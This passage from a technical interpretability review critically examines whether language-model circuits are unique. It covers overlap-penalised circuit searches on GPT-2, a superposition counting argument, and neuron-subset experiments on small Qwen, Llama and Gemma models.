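where the weights $\lambda$ set the balance between four aims:

- Fidelity ($L_F$) rewards the circuit for giving the original model's answer by itself.
- Sparsity ($L_S$) penalises the number of edges that are on.
- Completeness ($L_C$) rewards the rest of the network for guessing evenly between the possible answers once the circuit is gone.
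- Overlap ($L_O$) penalises edges that belong to $R$, the circuits found earlier.

The overlap loss is

$$L_O(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph and $\sigma$ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1.

This version of completeness simplifies the original definition, which Yu and colleagues attribute to Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022). Under that definition, a circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike when any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. There are far too many subsets to test them all.

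Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the smallest GPT-2 model and repeated some on Pythia-160M, which is similar in size. The tasks were the name task about Mary and John, several grammar tests (such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing"), and predicting variable names in the documentation of Python functions. A circuit counts as accurate on a prompt if it makes the right word more likely than one wrong word.

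For the name task, they found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the graph. Both chose the right name every time. The rest of the network was right 46.2% of the time with A removed and 45.8% with B removed, where guessing would give 50%. A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that are in at least one of them. Across nine test sets, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies between 91.3% and 100%.

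Two random sets of the same sizes as A and B would share about 46 edges, so A and B share roughly twice as many as expected by chance. Without the penalty, pairs of runs from different random starts overlapped by 18.5% to 26.4%. Comparing only random starts would therefore make the circuits look more tightly determined than they are.

### Why many circuits might add up to the same answer

Chen and colleagues attribute this variety to superposition. Superposition usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but their proof instead uses the fact that the effects of many edges add up in the output. If four edges raise the right name's score by 1, 3, 4 and 6, then the first and last edges together raise it by 7, and so do the middle two, although the two pairs share no edge.

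The proof runs as follows:

1. Approximate each edge's effect on the output scores as a fixed amount, so that a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges.
2. Consider all circuits with $s$ edges out of $E$. If no edge changes any score by more than $B$, every total lies between $-sB$ and $sB$.
3. Divide that range into bins of width $\delta$, for each of the $D$ output scores on all the prompts together. Two circuits must fall into the same bins if there are more circuits than combinations of bins:

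$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}.$$

4. If enough circuits fall into the same bins, at least two of them share few edges.
5. If the right answer leads by more than twice the largest change in any score, the answer stays the same.

The approximation in step 1 is doubtful here because it describes small changes around the full model, while the circuits in the experiments drop about 97% of the edges. The proof also ignores the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before each layer.

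A bigger gap is that sharing a bin only makes two circuits agree with each other, and both might favour the same wrong name. To show that both circuits are accurate, the proof assumes that their scores stay close to the full model's, which is most of what it was meant to show.

The counting argument also covers only about 290 prompts with two names each, because with 1,000 edges out of 32,500 and no edge's effect larger than $\delta$, the inequality holds for up to about 590 output scores. Matching totals may be much more common than this bound guarantees, since prompts for the same task resemble each other. In that case, the evidence would come from the experiment, and the theorem would add little to it.

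### Circuits the model uses and circuits the search assembles

Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from the backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. They believe the alternative circuits are all active while the model runs normally. Their tests don't establish this, and some of their results count against it.

If A and B were independent mechanisms, B should still work after A is removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and about 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit, yet accuracy falls to chance. One explanation is that B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, in which case the circuits aren't independent. The other is that B can work without the shared edges, but the 30,000 other edges interfere with it. B would then fail Bushnaq and colleagues' rule that turning other parts back on must do no harm, and it would be weak evidence about a model in which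 those parts are always on.

The completeness loss penalizes finding independent mechanisms separately. If a model had two mechanisms and the search removed only one, the rest of the network would still answer correctly and the loss would be high. The search can lower the loss by putting essential pieces of both mechanisms into one circuit.

Results from 20 penalised searches on the name task favour the explanation that the circuits share an essential core. Only 11 edges occur in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 occur in at least one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to converge on a common core, but they also report that the 11 edges alone reach an accuracy of over 90%. The circuits average about 930 edges, so two circuits can depend on the same few edges and still overlap very little.

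They then reduced the core to a chain of three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one attention head in the eleventh block, and from that head to the output. The chain alone picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Nothing reaches the head's query or key, so it can't select a name to attend to and presumably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. The chain might still work by counting names. The prompts mention the giver twice and the recipient once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower the giver's more. The search would have created this mechanism, since the head normally does receive queries and keys.

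Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy on the name task |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. Removing any one edge breaks the chain, so the table supports the stronger conclusion that the intact model hardly needs the chain, even though the chain alone can nearly do the task. The collapse after a second removal must have another cause, such as other paths that use the same edges.

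When they barred the search from using all three edges, it found no circuit for the name task with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they split the task by word order, so that the recipient was always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit for one half can copy the name in that position without identifying the giver. Narrow data allow shortcuts here, as in parameter decomposition, so these circuits are poor evidence that the model has another way of doing the full task.

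The same doubt applies to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another. The paper takes the clearest failures as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for different variants. That may be true, but a circuit that relies on a shortcut specific to one variant would also fail on the others.

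In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits for rare and common tokens differed in their edges, but edges specific to one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between ranges. To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found two mechanisms in those transformers.

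They also warn about a common way of scoring circuits that keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the selected edges.

Their low-overlap circuits seem best explained in the same way, as a small shared core surrounded by mostly interchangeable edges. This doesn't rule out independent mechanisms for some of the other tasks. A good test would be to turn the remaining edges back on in random or adversarial combinations and see which circuits still work.

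### Twelve neurons and all their subsets

The results also depend on the size of a circuit's components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are similar across examples of a task, but that removing one task's circuit reduces performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

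*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines small groups of neurons, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when 18 neurons are removed. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not how much of it is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them.

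The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. It measured the margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing them also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this group looks like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

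Yavuz then used a content-matched control, which replaces the neurons' activity with their activity on other questions of the same kind. The margin hardly changed, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The neurons' activity varies little between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Setting it to zero removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, but there is no sign that this signal carries information about Paris or Stockholm. A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this, because it only shows that the selected neurons matter more than others.

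The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer flips if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

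| Model | Answers flipped | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped answers with disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The last column counts the flipped answers for which two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to cause the flip. Yavuz identified these subsets from the margin and didn't check what text the model would generate. In the Lion King example, four subsets of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B passed a generation check, and all four contained the same two neurons.

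Part of the effect comes from disrupting the neurons, since overwriting them with activity from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, typically by 85% to 92% of its original size. The neurons therefore respond to the content of the question, unlike those in the first study, but inserting "Simba" can't explain all the flips.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Of the 15 flipped answers with an original margin below 4, 13 had disjoint subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results, and because the questions with small margins may differ in other ways.

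The pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three disjoint subsets that each flip it. If the margin starts at 6.5 and each neuron has the same effect as before, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two of the 12.

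If the effects added up exactly, two disjoint subsets could each flip the answer only if the whole group shifted the margin by more than twice the margin's size. The median shift was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen, where disjoint subsets were rarest, and 1.8 to 1.9 times in the other two models. The actual effects were roughly additive, though a subset's effect was usually slightly smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer can therefore be different portions of one total effect that is larger than necessary, rather than two mechanisms.

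This is a small study by a single author, with at most 11 questions per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. It compared each group with only one random group and intervened only on the last token of the prompt. The selection of 12 neurons also favoured those with strong individual effects, so it could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The content-matched control is the most useful part, because even one group that passes the usual checks but fails this control shows that those checks aren't enough.

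### What carries over to parameter decomposition

Circuit searches choose from a fixed list of edges or neurons. Parameter decomposition can also choose the directions its parts read from and write to, so it has more ways to reproduce an output by the wrong computation. Its parts must also sum to the original weights, but this constraint helps rule out wrong computations mainly when masks turn the filler back on. Chen and colleagues do not test their circuits in this way.

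Parameter decomposition also has to match the model's whole output distribution instead of a choice between two words. Using a different search method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits for the name task overlapped by 6.4% when the loss concerned only the task, and by 34% when it was the KL divergence over the full vocabulary. They think the higher overlap only makes the circuits look stable. But a stricter criterion should leave fewer acceptable circuits, so the low overlaps can't be assumed to apply to methods that use one.

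The content-matched control would be easy to apply to a decomposition. Ablation shrinks a subcomponent's contribution towards zero, so a subcomponent that supplies the same constant on every import line could count as important for "import numpy as". The control would replace the subcomponent's $V^\top x$ on this prompt with its value on "import pandas as". If the prediction stays the same, the model isn't using that subcomponent to distinguish numpy from pandas.

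Fitting a second decomposition with a penalty for overlap with the first would be a stronger test of uniqueness than comparing random starts. If the second decomposition's reconstruction, minimality and adversarial losses are as low as the first's, those losses and the data don't identify the mechanism. The penalty would have to compare sums of subcomponents that work together. Otherwise the second decomposition could avoid the penalty by splitting the same matrix along different directions, as with the identity matrix in the five-feature network.
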